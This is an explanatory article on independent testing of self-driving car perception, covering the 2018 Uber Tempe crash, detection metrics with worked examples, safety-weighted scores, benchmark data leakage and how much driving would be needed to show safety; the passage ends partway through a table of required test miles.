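# Independent testing of perception safety in self-driving cars, and how failures reach developers

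## What does the perception system of a self-driving car do, and how is it tested?

Engineers usually divide the work of a self-driving car into perception, planning and control. The perception system consists of sensors and the software that detects, classifies and locates what surrounds the car. It produces a description of the scene, which the planner uses to choose a path and a speed. The control system then turns that plan into steering and braking. The planner has little information beyond this description and a stored map, so if the description leaves out a pedestrian, the car will drive as though no one were there.

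Developers test perception largely on data from their own fleets. Whether an outsider can check the result with other data depends on what they test, which record of the road they compare it with, and who helps them.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published a timeline of what the car's software computed in the ten seconds before the crash. The timeline is an unusually detailed public record of what a perception system does.

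The car, a modified Volvo XC90, carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar. A camera records ambient light, so it captures signs and traffic lights but does not measure distance directly. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the echo's delay and speed from the shift in its frequency. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of points that traces the shapes of objects. Weather affects each sensor differently. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, show recordings in which fog, rain and snow blur the camera image and snowflakes fill the lidar data with false points. Radar's main weakness is coarse resolution, especially at long range.

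The software then identifies objects in these signals. Detection picks out a part of the signal that probably comes from a single object, and classification labels it, for example as a "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links detections of the same object over time, which gives its heading and speed. Fusion combines data from different sensors on the same object. In many designs, the result is an object list, which gives each detected road user's class, position, size and speed. Other software then predicts where each object will go.

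In Tempe, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software classed her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar also detected her, and the software changed the class to "other", its label for unknown objects. At 4.2 seconds it changed the class back to "vehicle". It then switched several times between those two classes before choosing "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2, and the timeline doesn't show "pedestrian" at any point.

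The changes in classification mattered because the software was designed to drop an object's tracking history each time its class changed. Without a history, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When one class lasted long enough, the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car struck her at about 39 mph.

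By a rough calculation, the car had enough room to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and at that speed it needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's own limits on automatic braking (7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s³). The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, but the software had misclassified her and predicted the wrong path. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone, and that failings at Uber contributed. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

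Newer designs give the planner more than a list of objects. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a component that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both objects and "embeddings", which are learned strings of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Comparing just the object list with the road therefore checks only part of what the planner receives.

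The Volvo in Tempe also had factory-fitted driver assistance, including a system to avoid collisions with pedestrians, which was designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving. Driver assistance supports a person who has to keep watching the road, while automated driving performs the whole task within set limits, such as a mapped area. Pandharipande and colleagues describe a common architecture for both, and the same perception tests can serve both. If driver assistance misses a pedestrian, the driver may still notice, but a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no driver to catch the error. Uber's test car used automated driving but relied on a human operator as the safeguard.

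Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Perception often goes wrong without any such failure. A separate industry standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise in a fault-free system, for instance because it cannot correctly perceive its environment. The standard uses the term *triggering condition* for a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a system reaction which may lead to a hazardous event. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. A person pushing a bicycle across a street, away from any crosswalk, also fits the definition.

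### What counts as an error

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts errors in an object list into errors of existence, class and state. Existence errors are missed detections (false negatives), where the system does not report a real object, and false detections (false positives), where it reports an object that is not there. In a class error, the system gives an object the wrong label, such as labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist. In a state error, it gets the object's position, size or speed wrong. Reducing one kind of error can make another worse. For example, Uber's one-second delay guarded against false detections but used up most of the time left to react.

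The number of errors in each of these categories depends on the rule a tester uses to pair reported objects with real ones. One common rule accepts a pair if the centres are within 2 metres of each other, and another accepts it if the outlines overlap by at least 50%. In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) gives the example of a system that detects only the rear end of a truck. The centres are too far apart, so the truck counts as one missed and one false detection, even though the system correctly located the part that matters to the car behind it. Some benchmarks also pair only objects of the same class, so a misclassified road user counts as two errors too.

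The same choice would change the score in Tempe. If the tester pairs detections with real objects by position alone, and the reported positions were accurate, the system detected the woman continuously from early on. If the classes must also match, it missed her the whole time and reported a series of objects that were not there.

### The four parts of a test

Hoss and colleagues borrow a definition of testing with four parts: a statement about the system (the criterion), a number that expresses it (the metric), specified test conditions (the scenario) and knowledge of the ideal result to compare with the output (the reference). A test based on the Tempe case might require the system to detect at least 99 of 100 pedestrians within 80 metres. The metric would be the share of pedestrians detected, the scenario would be a lit street at night with people crossing between junctions, and the reference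 would be a separate record of where those people were.

The criterion is the hardest part to justify, including the choice of 99 and 80 metres. Even "pedestrian" is hard to define, since it is unclear whether the word covers a woman walking beside a bicycle. Developers mostly define it through examples in the training data, so testers have no written specification to check against.

Reference data has weaknesses too. Hoss and colleagues reserve "ground truth" for a perfect description of the world and use "reference" for the best approximation a tester can get. The most common method is to have people label recordings from the car's own sensors. That works for testing the software, but it is a poor check on the sensors themselves, because someone hidden from the sensors will usually be hidden from the labellers too. A satellite receiver can locate a pedestrian to within a few centimetres,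 but the pedestrian has to carry it, for example in a backpack, which changes how they appear to the car's sensors. A drone can record the area behind parked vehicles from above, but not through treetops, and the tester has to align its clock and coordinates with the car's.

The hosts of public benchmarks such as KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used collections of recorded street scenes, choose the scenarios, reference data and metrics in advance. The remaining criterion is that a new algorithm should rank above earlier ones, which is a reasonable aim for research but does not set a level at which a system passes.

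### The usual scores, worked through once

Suppose the reference data for a small test contains five pedestrians. The system reports six boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Four boxes each match a different pedestrian, the other two surround a poster and a shrub, and one pedestrian has no box.

*Precision* is the share of reported objects that are real, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the system reports:

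$$\text{precision}=\frac{4}{4+2}\approx 0.67 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.80$$

Both depend on how confident the system must be in a box before it counts. The table adds the boxes one at a time, starting with the one the system is most confident in.

| Box | Confidence | Real pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
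| 3 | 0.80 | no (poster) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no (shrub) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A developer who discards everything below 0.60 gets rid of the shrub and loses a pedestrian. *Average precision* condenses the whole trade-off into one number. In its simplest form it takes the precision at each row where a new pedestrian turns up, counts zero for any pedestrian never found, and averages over all five:

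$$\text{AP}=\frac{1.00+1.00+0.75+0.67+0}{5}\approx 0.68$$

Benchmarks sample this curve differently, so values from different benchmarks may not be comparable. The mean of the average precisions for several classes is called the *mean average precision*, or mAP.

A detected box usually counts as a match if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the reference box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose box 4 is the same size as the pedestrian's reference box, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.60. That is a match at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.70 the same box counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed, so precision falls to 0.50, recall to 0.60 and average precision to 0.50.

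*Mean IoU* is used for a different task, in which the software labels every pixel of an image. The tester computes the IoU for each class and averages the results. For example, suppose an image of 100,000 pixels has only two classes, pedestrian and background, and the pedestrian is the same shifted rectangle. The pedestrian's IoU is 0.60, the background's is 95,000 divided by 97,000, or 0.98, and the mean is 0.79.

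If the system misses one of the five pedestrians, each of these scores is the same whether she is on a far pavement or directly in front of the car. Researchers have proposed metrics that weight errors by how dangerous they are, but the standard metrics do not.

### Open loop and closed loop

All the scores above come from *open-loop* tests, in which the tester feeds recorded sensor data to the software and compares its output with the reference. The output doesn't affect the next recorded frame, so testers can run many software versions on the same recording. Replaying the Tempe data could show whether new software keeps track of the woman when it changes how it classifies her, but not whether the car would have stopped.

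That takes a *closed-loop* test, in which a car on a track or in a simulator acts on the output. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images no longer match its position, so the simulator has to produce new ones. Waymo (2026) presents a generative model that can do this. In one example, a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle continues in artificial camera and lidar images. How well such images can replace real ones remains an open question, particularly for perception. Hoss and colleagues argue that real-world tests remain essential because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to replicate.

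### Three meanings of "independent"

An independent test can mean that someone other than the developer collected the data, ran the test, or judged the result. Tests frequently meet only one or two of these conditions, though people often use "independent" as if it meant all three.

In the Tempe investigation, only the judgement was independent. Uber's car had recorded the data, and Uber produced the playback at the NTSB's request; the investigators then built the timeline and drew their own conclusions. When a developer tests its software on a public dataset, only the data is independent, because the developer runs the software and decides whether the score is good enough. Benchmark leaderboards, as Hoss describes them, rank submissions against labels that the host withholds, so the developer controls neither the data nor the scoring. The developer still runs the software, however, and it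 may not be the software that drives any car.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its technology detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind a stopped vehicle (Education Week, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company also said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own peer-reviewed model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison relies on Waymo's own data and analysis.

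The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, has since opened an investigation. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the investigation concerns whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, which prompt detection alone would not settle. The NTSB is also investigating, and Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the agency's preliminary findings draw on footage from a school surveillance camera as well as the car's own cameras. Such footage can help establish when the child stepped into the road, but only Waymo's logs record when she entered the car's object list.

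## What does a high benchmark score say about safety?

Benchmarks let researchers compare algorithms on equal terms. Every team that enters the nuScenes detection benchmark uses the same 1,000 scenes, so none can get a better score by choosing easier streets. Each scene is 20 seconds long and comes from busy streets in Boston or Singapore, with objects of ten classes marked twice a second. The same matching rule and formula apply to every team. The host withholds the annotations for the test scenes, so teams cannot tune their software to them directly, although a team that submits often enough can still learn something about them from its scores.

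Benchmarks are also fast. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed about four minutes to score a detector on logged data, but three days to drive it around a set of simulated routes. At that speed, a researcher can test every small change to a detector, with no risk to anyone.

Concluding that a car is safe from a good benchmark score requires further assumptions. The score must reflect the errors that cause crashes, and it must hold up on other roads and with other sensors. The software must also have achieved the score by perceiving the scene, and some software has scored well on nuScenes without doing so.

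### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 cars and 100 pedestrians, and neither reports anything that is not there. Detector A misses ten cars parked about 45 metres away in side streets. Detector B misses ten pedestrians standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead and about to cross. Each detector finds 190 of the 200 road users, so both have a recall of 0.95. Each has an average precision of 0.90 for the class with the misses and 1.00 for the other, so both have an mAP of 0.95.

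The two detectors' errors have very different consequences on the road. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 18 metres to stop. If detector B had reported the pedestrian at 25 metres, the car could have stopped with 7 metres to spare. If it first reports her when she is in the lane 15 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 23 km/h. Detector A's misses don't affect the drive, as long as it detects the parked cars before the vehicle gets near them.

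The nuScenes benchmark has a more elaborate headline score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), but it has the same gap. Half of it is the mAP. The other half averages five errors $e_k$ in the boxes that the detector did match, covering position, size, heading, speed and an attribute such as whether a car is parked:

$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP}+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right]$$

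A detector draws no box around a pedestrian it misses, so the miss can only affect the mAP half of the score. Because errors are capped at 1, a detector that misjudges speeds by 5 m/s on average loses no more points than one that misjudges them by 1 m/s.

### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

One way to tell detector A from detector B is to measure how much each error would change what the car does. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on about 1.2 million trajectories in nuScenes to predict where a human-driven car will go next, given a map and the boxes around nearby objects over the previous two seconds. For each quarter-second of roughly the next four seconds, the network estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre cell of a grid.

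To score a detector, they run the network twice on the same scene, once with the reference boxes and once with the detector's boxes. They then compare the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and add up the results over the time steps:

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\text{reference boxes})\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\text{detected boxes})\bigr)$$

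A perfect detector has a PKL (planning KL-divergence) of zero. A simplified example with one time step and a grid of two cells, "wait before the crossing" and "drive on", shows how PKL separates the two detectors. With the pedestrian present, the network gives these cells probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If deleting the pedestrian swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 1.76$. If deleting a distant parked car only changes the original probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.002.

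The method works only if the network drives sensibly. The cell it rated most probable was correct 19% of the time, and its best guess was on average 1.27 metres from where the human driver went. Philion and colleagues claim only that this is good enough to rank errors. If the network had never learned to slow down for people at the kerb, it would make the same prediction with or without them, and detector B would not be penalised. The method also assumes that other road users do not react to the car during those few seconds.

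Philion and colleagues first tested PKL by deleting five vehicles at a time from nuScenes scenes. NDS stayed roughly the same whichever five they removed, while PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. They then picked 75 scenes in which the two scores disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. However, the errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that the workers had not fully understood the task. Opinions about which errors look dangerous also don't show which errors lead to crashes.

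Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the amount an error changes the car's plan does not reliably show how dangerous the error is. A phantom traffic cone can send a car on a wide but harmless detour. If the software places a real cone slightly to one side of its true position, the car may swerve only a little and hit it. Li and Yang instead use a planner that assigns a value to every manoeuvre it considers. They calculate how much the error reduces the best manoeuvre's advantage in value over each of the others, and take the largest reduction as the score.

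In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car travelling at 14 m/s with gentle brakes needs about 30 metres to stop, and its detector misses a stationary obstacle ahead. PKL gives the worst score when the obstacle is closest. Li and Yang's metric gives the worst score at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have crashed even with perfect perception. A car with stronger brakes stops in about 20 metres, so the same misses have different consequences for that car. In 258 pairs of scenes on which the metrics disagreed, ten human drivers preferred Li and Yang's ranking to PKL's 61% of the time and to NDS's 82% of the time.

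Li and Yang accept that such scores hold only for the planner used to produce them. This is a problem for an independent tester who has a company's detector but not its planner. The tester has to use a different planner, and so measures the danger for a combination of detector and planner that no car on the road uses.

### Scoring an error by physics

Other metrics do without a planner and calculate the danger from speeds and distances. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, work out how hard the car would have to brake to avoid an object that the detector has missed. If both keep a constant speed until the car brakes, the required deceleration is

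$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ the distance and $t$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The score for a missed object is the highest value reached while the detector is missing it. For the pedestrian in the lane 15 metres ahead, the formula gives 8.9 m/s², well into their most severe category, which begins at 6. A parked car 45 metres away would need only 2.4 m/s² even if it stood in the lane. For phantom objects they add up the speed that the car would lose for no reason.

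Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three detection and tracking systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, a similar dataset from six American cities. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error, so a plain error count greatly overstates the danger. Many of the critical errors did not matter either. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical were outside the test car's path, half of them more than 20 metres to the side. They counted as critical because the method does not take lanes into account. The published results cover cars and trucks but not pedestrians. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, but say the scores are unsuitable for certifying safety.

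Other metrics factor in how badly a collision would hurt someone. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a KITTI scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. The paper's metric gives the scene a safety score of zero because one of the four missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill.

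Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, extend this to lanes. They argue for scoring objects and lanes together because one error can make another worse. Missing a car in the next lane may do no harm if the software correctly locates the edge of its own lane, but if it also misplaces the lane, it may steer into that car.

One safety metric multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1 for each object. *Criticality* measures how soon the object could be in a collision, and falls from close to 1 at one second away to close to 0 at four seconds. *Severity* comes from statistical models of real crashes. For a 40-year-old pedestrian struck at 50 km/h, the metric's formulas give a probability of about 5% for death and about 80% for serious injury. When the metric combines the objects in a scene, the worst one counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one and the next worst four times as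 much, so that many easy detections don't offset one dangerous miss.

They then merge the object score with a lane score in a way that favours the worse of the two:

$$S=1-\left(\frac{(1-S_{\text{obj}})^5+(1-S_{\text{lane}})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.39, whereas their ordinary average is 0.60. A final step lowers the score if the software misses an object inside a lane it has also misplaced, and raises it slightly if a correctly placed lane keeps the car away from the missed object.

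Gamerdinger and colleagues tried the metric on 159 accident scenarios. In one of them, a car approaches from the left and the software never detects it. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. They generated the detections with statistical models of a sensor rather than testing real detectors, which let them create dangerous misses at will. The trial therefore shows that the metric responds to danger as they intended, but not whether cars with higher-scoring detectors crash less.

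Pedestrians remain the hardest case. In *EPSM*, a pedestrian counts as fully critical if the car is inside a circle around them whose radius is the distance they would cover in four seconds at their current speed, or 5 to 6 metres at a normal walk. By that rule alone, the circle around someone standing still at the kerb has a radius of zero, and these are the pedestrians detector B misses. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem with a metric based on uncertainty about how pedestrians and other vulnerable road users will move.

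### Do safety-aware scores predict driving better?

Two research groups have compared detectors' benchmark scores with how a car drives when it uses them. Schreier and colleagues tested sixteen detectors, which they made by saving eight designs halfway through training and again at the end. They ran each detector in the same driving software on 36 busy routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

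Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison from their earlier work in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. They had designed a score that measures whether the reported box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. If the back of a truck is 20 metres ahead, a box that starts at 21 metres is more dangerous than one that starts at 19, but standard metrics score both the same. The researchers average this coverage score with NDS to get NDS-USC.

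The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the simulated driving, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Score | Overall driving score (Schreier and colleagues) | Collisions (Schreier and colleagues) | Collision rate (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision or mAP | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 | – |
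| NDS-USC | – | – | 0.925 |

The ordinary scores do well here, which is the best evidence in their favour. Schreier and colleagues also found that plain average precision predicted collisions better than the change in the planned path, a simpler measure related to PKL, at least with the one planner they used. Giving nearby objects more weight improved the prediction further. Average precision weighted this way had a correlation of 0.955 with collisions, though a lower one with the overall driving score.

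These numbers deserve some caution. With only sixteen detectors, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.805 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, and for 0.852 from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the ranking of average precision and NDS is tentative. Half of the detectors had completed only half of their training, and predicting that a half-trained detector will drive worse is easier than separating two good ones. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores from the same simulated drives in which they counted the collisions, so their result does not show that a score from one place predicts driving in another. Liao and colleagues were testing a metric they had designed themselves.

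Their newer experiments show more directly how a gain can nearly disappear when the scoring changes. They compared a detector that uses only the car's lidar with one that also uses roadside lidar. On objects visible from the car, the roadside data raised the mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. When they changed the matching rule so that boxes placed too far from the car lost more credit, the two detectors scored 55.1 and 55.8. The roadside data had helped the detector find objects, but it had also shifted many boxes slightly away from the car.

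In another experiment, they retrained SparseDrive, a model that handles both perception and planning, to put more weight on the near side of each object. The original version had the higher detection score (an NDS of 52.4, against 51.5 after retraining), but more of its planned paths led to a collision (0.111%, against 0.078%).

### The same detector on other data

So far, each detector's test data has closely resembled its training data. Researchers have known for years that scores fall when the two differ. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. The datasets included KITTI, from Karlsruhe in Germany, and several from the United States. Accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because cars in the American data are bigger. A simple correction for average car size recovered much of the loss.

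A detector can lose points for misjudging a car's size even when it finds the car. Suppose a detector trained on small cars reports a box 4.0 metres long, 1.7 wide and 1.5 high, centred on a car that measures 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.7. The box fills 10.2 of the car's 16.3 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.63. KITTI requires 0.70 for cars, so the detector is marked down for one missed car and one false detection. The error still matters, because the back of the car is 40 centimetres closer than the software reports. Failing to see the car would be much worse, but the score does not distinguish between the two errors.

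Pedestrian detectors have had similar trouble. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, tested detectors on datasets not used to train them. Specialised designs that had scored very well on the dataset they were trained on did poorly on others, because they were suited to the original benchmark. A general-purpose object detector handled the change better.

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey by two engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, still lists changes in surroundings and sensor set-up among the main weaknesses of models trained for a single perception task. Sathyam and Li expect large models with broad prior training to adapt better. That expectation is a reason to repeat the cross-dataset tests with such models rather than skip them.

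Kaul and colleagues recently ran the same three systems on two datasets, and their results suggest that rankings can shift. The table shows the results for cars. "Phantom braking" is the total speed that the car would have lost by braking for objects that were not there.

| System | Recall, nuScenes | Recall, Argoverse 2 | Phantom braking, nuScenes (m/s) | Phantom braking, Argoverse 2 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
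| Megvii detector with AB3DMOT tracker | 0.70 | 0.54 | 60,242 | 5,315 |
| CenterPoint | 0.67 | 0.60 | 39,955 | 12,025 |
| BEVFusion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 4,723 | 1,780 |

The Megvii system has the highest recall on nuScenes and the lowest on Argoverse 2. Megvii and CenterPoint also swap ranks on phantom braking between the two datasets, while BEVFusion causes the least on both. Kaul and colleagues did not design this as a transfer test, and some of the change comes from the data. For example, Argoverse 2 has labels ten times a second instead of twice, which reveals many short-lived phantoms. They also used the same confidence threshold throughout, although a confidence of 0.1 does not mean the same thing for every detector.

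If a company's detector does badly on an independent tester's data, the cause may be poor perception, but it may also be a different camera height, bigger cars in the new data, or labels that contain mistakes or follow different conventions. The company can reasonably object to the result until the tester has separated these causes. The comparison is cleanest when the tester collects the new data with the same sensors as the company's car.

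### Streets the software has already seen

Scores can also be too high because the test data is too close to the training data. The clearest case is online mapping, in which software draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from sensor data instead of a stored map. It is meant for roads that nobody has mapped.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined two popular datasets and found that 85% of the test samples in nuScenes, and 42% in Argoverse 2, lay within 5 metres of a training sample. The publishers had divided the recordings by time, which keeps a single drive from appearing in both the training and test sets. But nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres, and the cars passed the same places repeatedly. Software could therefore score well by recognising a building or a sign and recalling the road layout it had learned there.

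Lilja and colleagues then divided both datasets by place. In the milder version, training and test data come from different parts of the same cities but have a similar mix of districts and, on nuScenes, a similar mix of weather and time of day. This cut the overlap to about 1% on nuScenes and to zero on Argoverse 2. In the harder version, whole cities or districts appear only in the test data. When they retrained and retested leading methods on the new divisions, the mAP of some fell by more than 45 points on a 100-point scale.

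Because of the leak, researchers had also misjudged which designs work. Some choices that had seemed clearly helpful, such as extra training on depth, mattered less or had a different effect on the new divisions. If some methods are better at memorising than others, a leak may make rankings wrong as well as inflate scores.

It is less clear how far this applies to detecting road users. Lilja and colleagues consider splitting the data by time fair for object detection, since a moving car will not be in the same place on another day. But a detector may still learn from the background, for example that a certain corner usually has parked cars. For a robotaxi that drives in only one district, knowing the streets is a real advantage, so a test on those streets is fair as long as nobody uses the result to support a launch in another city.

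### Good planning scores without looking

The most extreme shortcut appeared in tests of end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. On nuScenes, researchers usually score such a model in an open-loop test, which compares its path with the human driver's. The main measure is the *L2 error*, the average distance in metres between the two paths.

If a car is moving straight ahead at 10 m/s, a program with no sensors that assumes constant speed will predict that it has travelled 10, 20 and 30 metres after one, two and three seconds. If the driver slows gently, at 0.3 m/s², the car will have travelled 9.85, 19.4 and 28.65 metres, so the program's average error is 0.70 metres. Liao and colleagues give average errors of 0.73 metres for UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, and 0.59 metres for SparseDrive.

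In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small neural network that received the car's recent path, speed and similar data (its *ego status*) but no camera images or lidar. It had the lowest average L2 error in the comparison, about 20% lower than that of models that used sensors.

Part of the reason is the data. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), about 75% of nuScenes is simple straight-ahead driving, where most of what a car will do next can be predicted from its current speed. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also attributes the strong results of such blind models to this imbalance.

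Models with cameras can have the same problem. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers gave one such model, VAD, a false speed of zero, and its L2 error rose by more than 800%. It also did much worse on turns than on straight roads. Even a good model might plan badly when given a false speed, so the 800% increase doesn't give us a corrected score for VAD. But it does show how heavily VAD relied on the speedometer when its camera images could have shown that the car was moving.

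So a good planned path does not prove that the perception software detected anything. Liao and colleagues' collision figures for SparseDrive come from the same kind of test on nuScenes and need the same caution. Planner-based scores such as PKL can also miss perception failures, because if the planner mostly continues straight ahead, deleting a pedestrian will hardly change its plan.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) briefly defends open-loop tests, arguing that they are efficient and that the main problem is the choice of test data and metrics. This fits the findings of *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018). Two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently, but better-chosen test data and metrics made the scores match driving quality much more closely.

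Progress on this has been modest. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two existing measures had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with overall driving quality in simulation, and a new one had a correlation of 0.69. All three are lower than the 0.805 that Schreier and colleagues found for plain average precision, although the tasks and simulations differ. Benchmarks that test only whether a system identifies what is on the road seem harder to cheat than those that test where it decides the car should go.

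### A ranking on similar data

A higher detection score is good evidence that one detector is better than another on roads and sensors like those in the benchmark. The evidence is stronger when the gap is wide, when the training and test data come from different places, and when the detectors rank in the same order under a metric that gives more weight to nearby objects. Developers can use such a ranking to choose between two designs, and outsiders can use it to spot a detector that is clearly worse than the others.

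A high benchmark score does not measure how often a detector will miss someone who is about to step into the road. Detectors A and B both have an mAP of 0.95. A safety-aware metric would distinguish them, but only on the dangerous moments that the recordings happen to contain, and the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes total about five and a half hours of driving.

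## How much test data would show that perception is safe?

Short tests expose frequent failures but reveal very little about rare ones. A detector could miss no one in nuScenes' five and a half hours of driving and still dangerously miss someone every two hours, on average, on the road.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same small probability $p$ of failure, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one tells us nothing about the others. The probability of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean result becomes implausible. With the usual cut-off of 5%,

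$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the rule of three. After $n$ independent trials with no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

If the target is no more than one dangerous miss in ten million hours of driving, the tester needs 30 million hours without a dangerous miss. That would take 100 cars about 34 years of driving day and night. If the cars have one dangerous miss, the tester needs about 47 million hours in total.

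Ten million hours of test data would not be enough, because a system that fails once in ten million hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through that many hours without failing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proves more generally that $1/p$ trials cannot reliably distinguish a car with accident probability $p$ from one that never has accidents.

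### Miles without a death

The best-known application of this arithmetic to whole cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the data it uses, Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles required for each kind of event, at 95% confidence.

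| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

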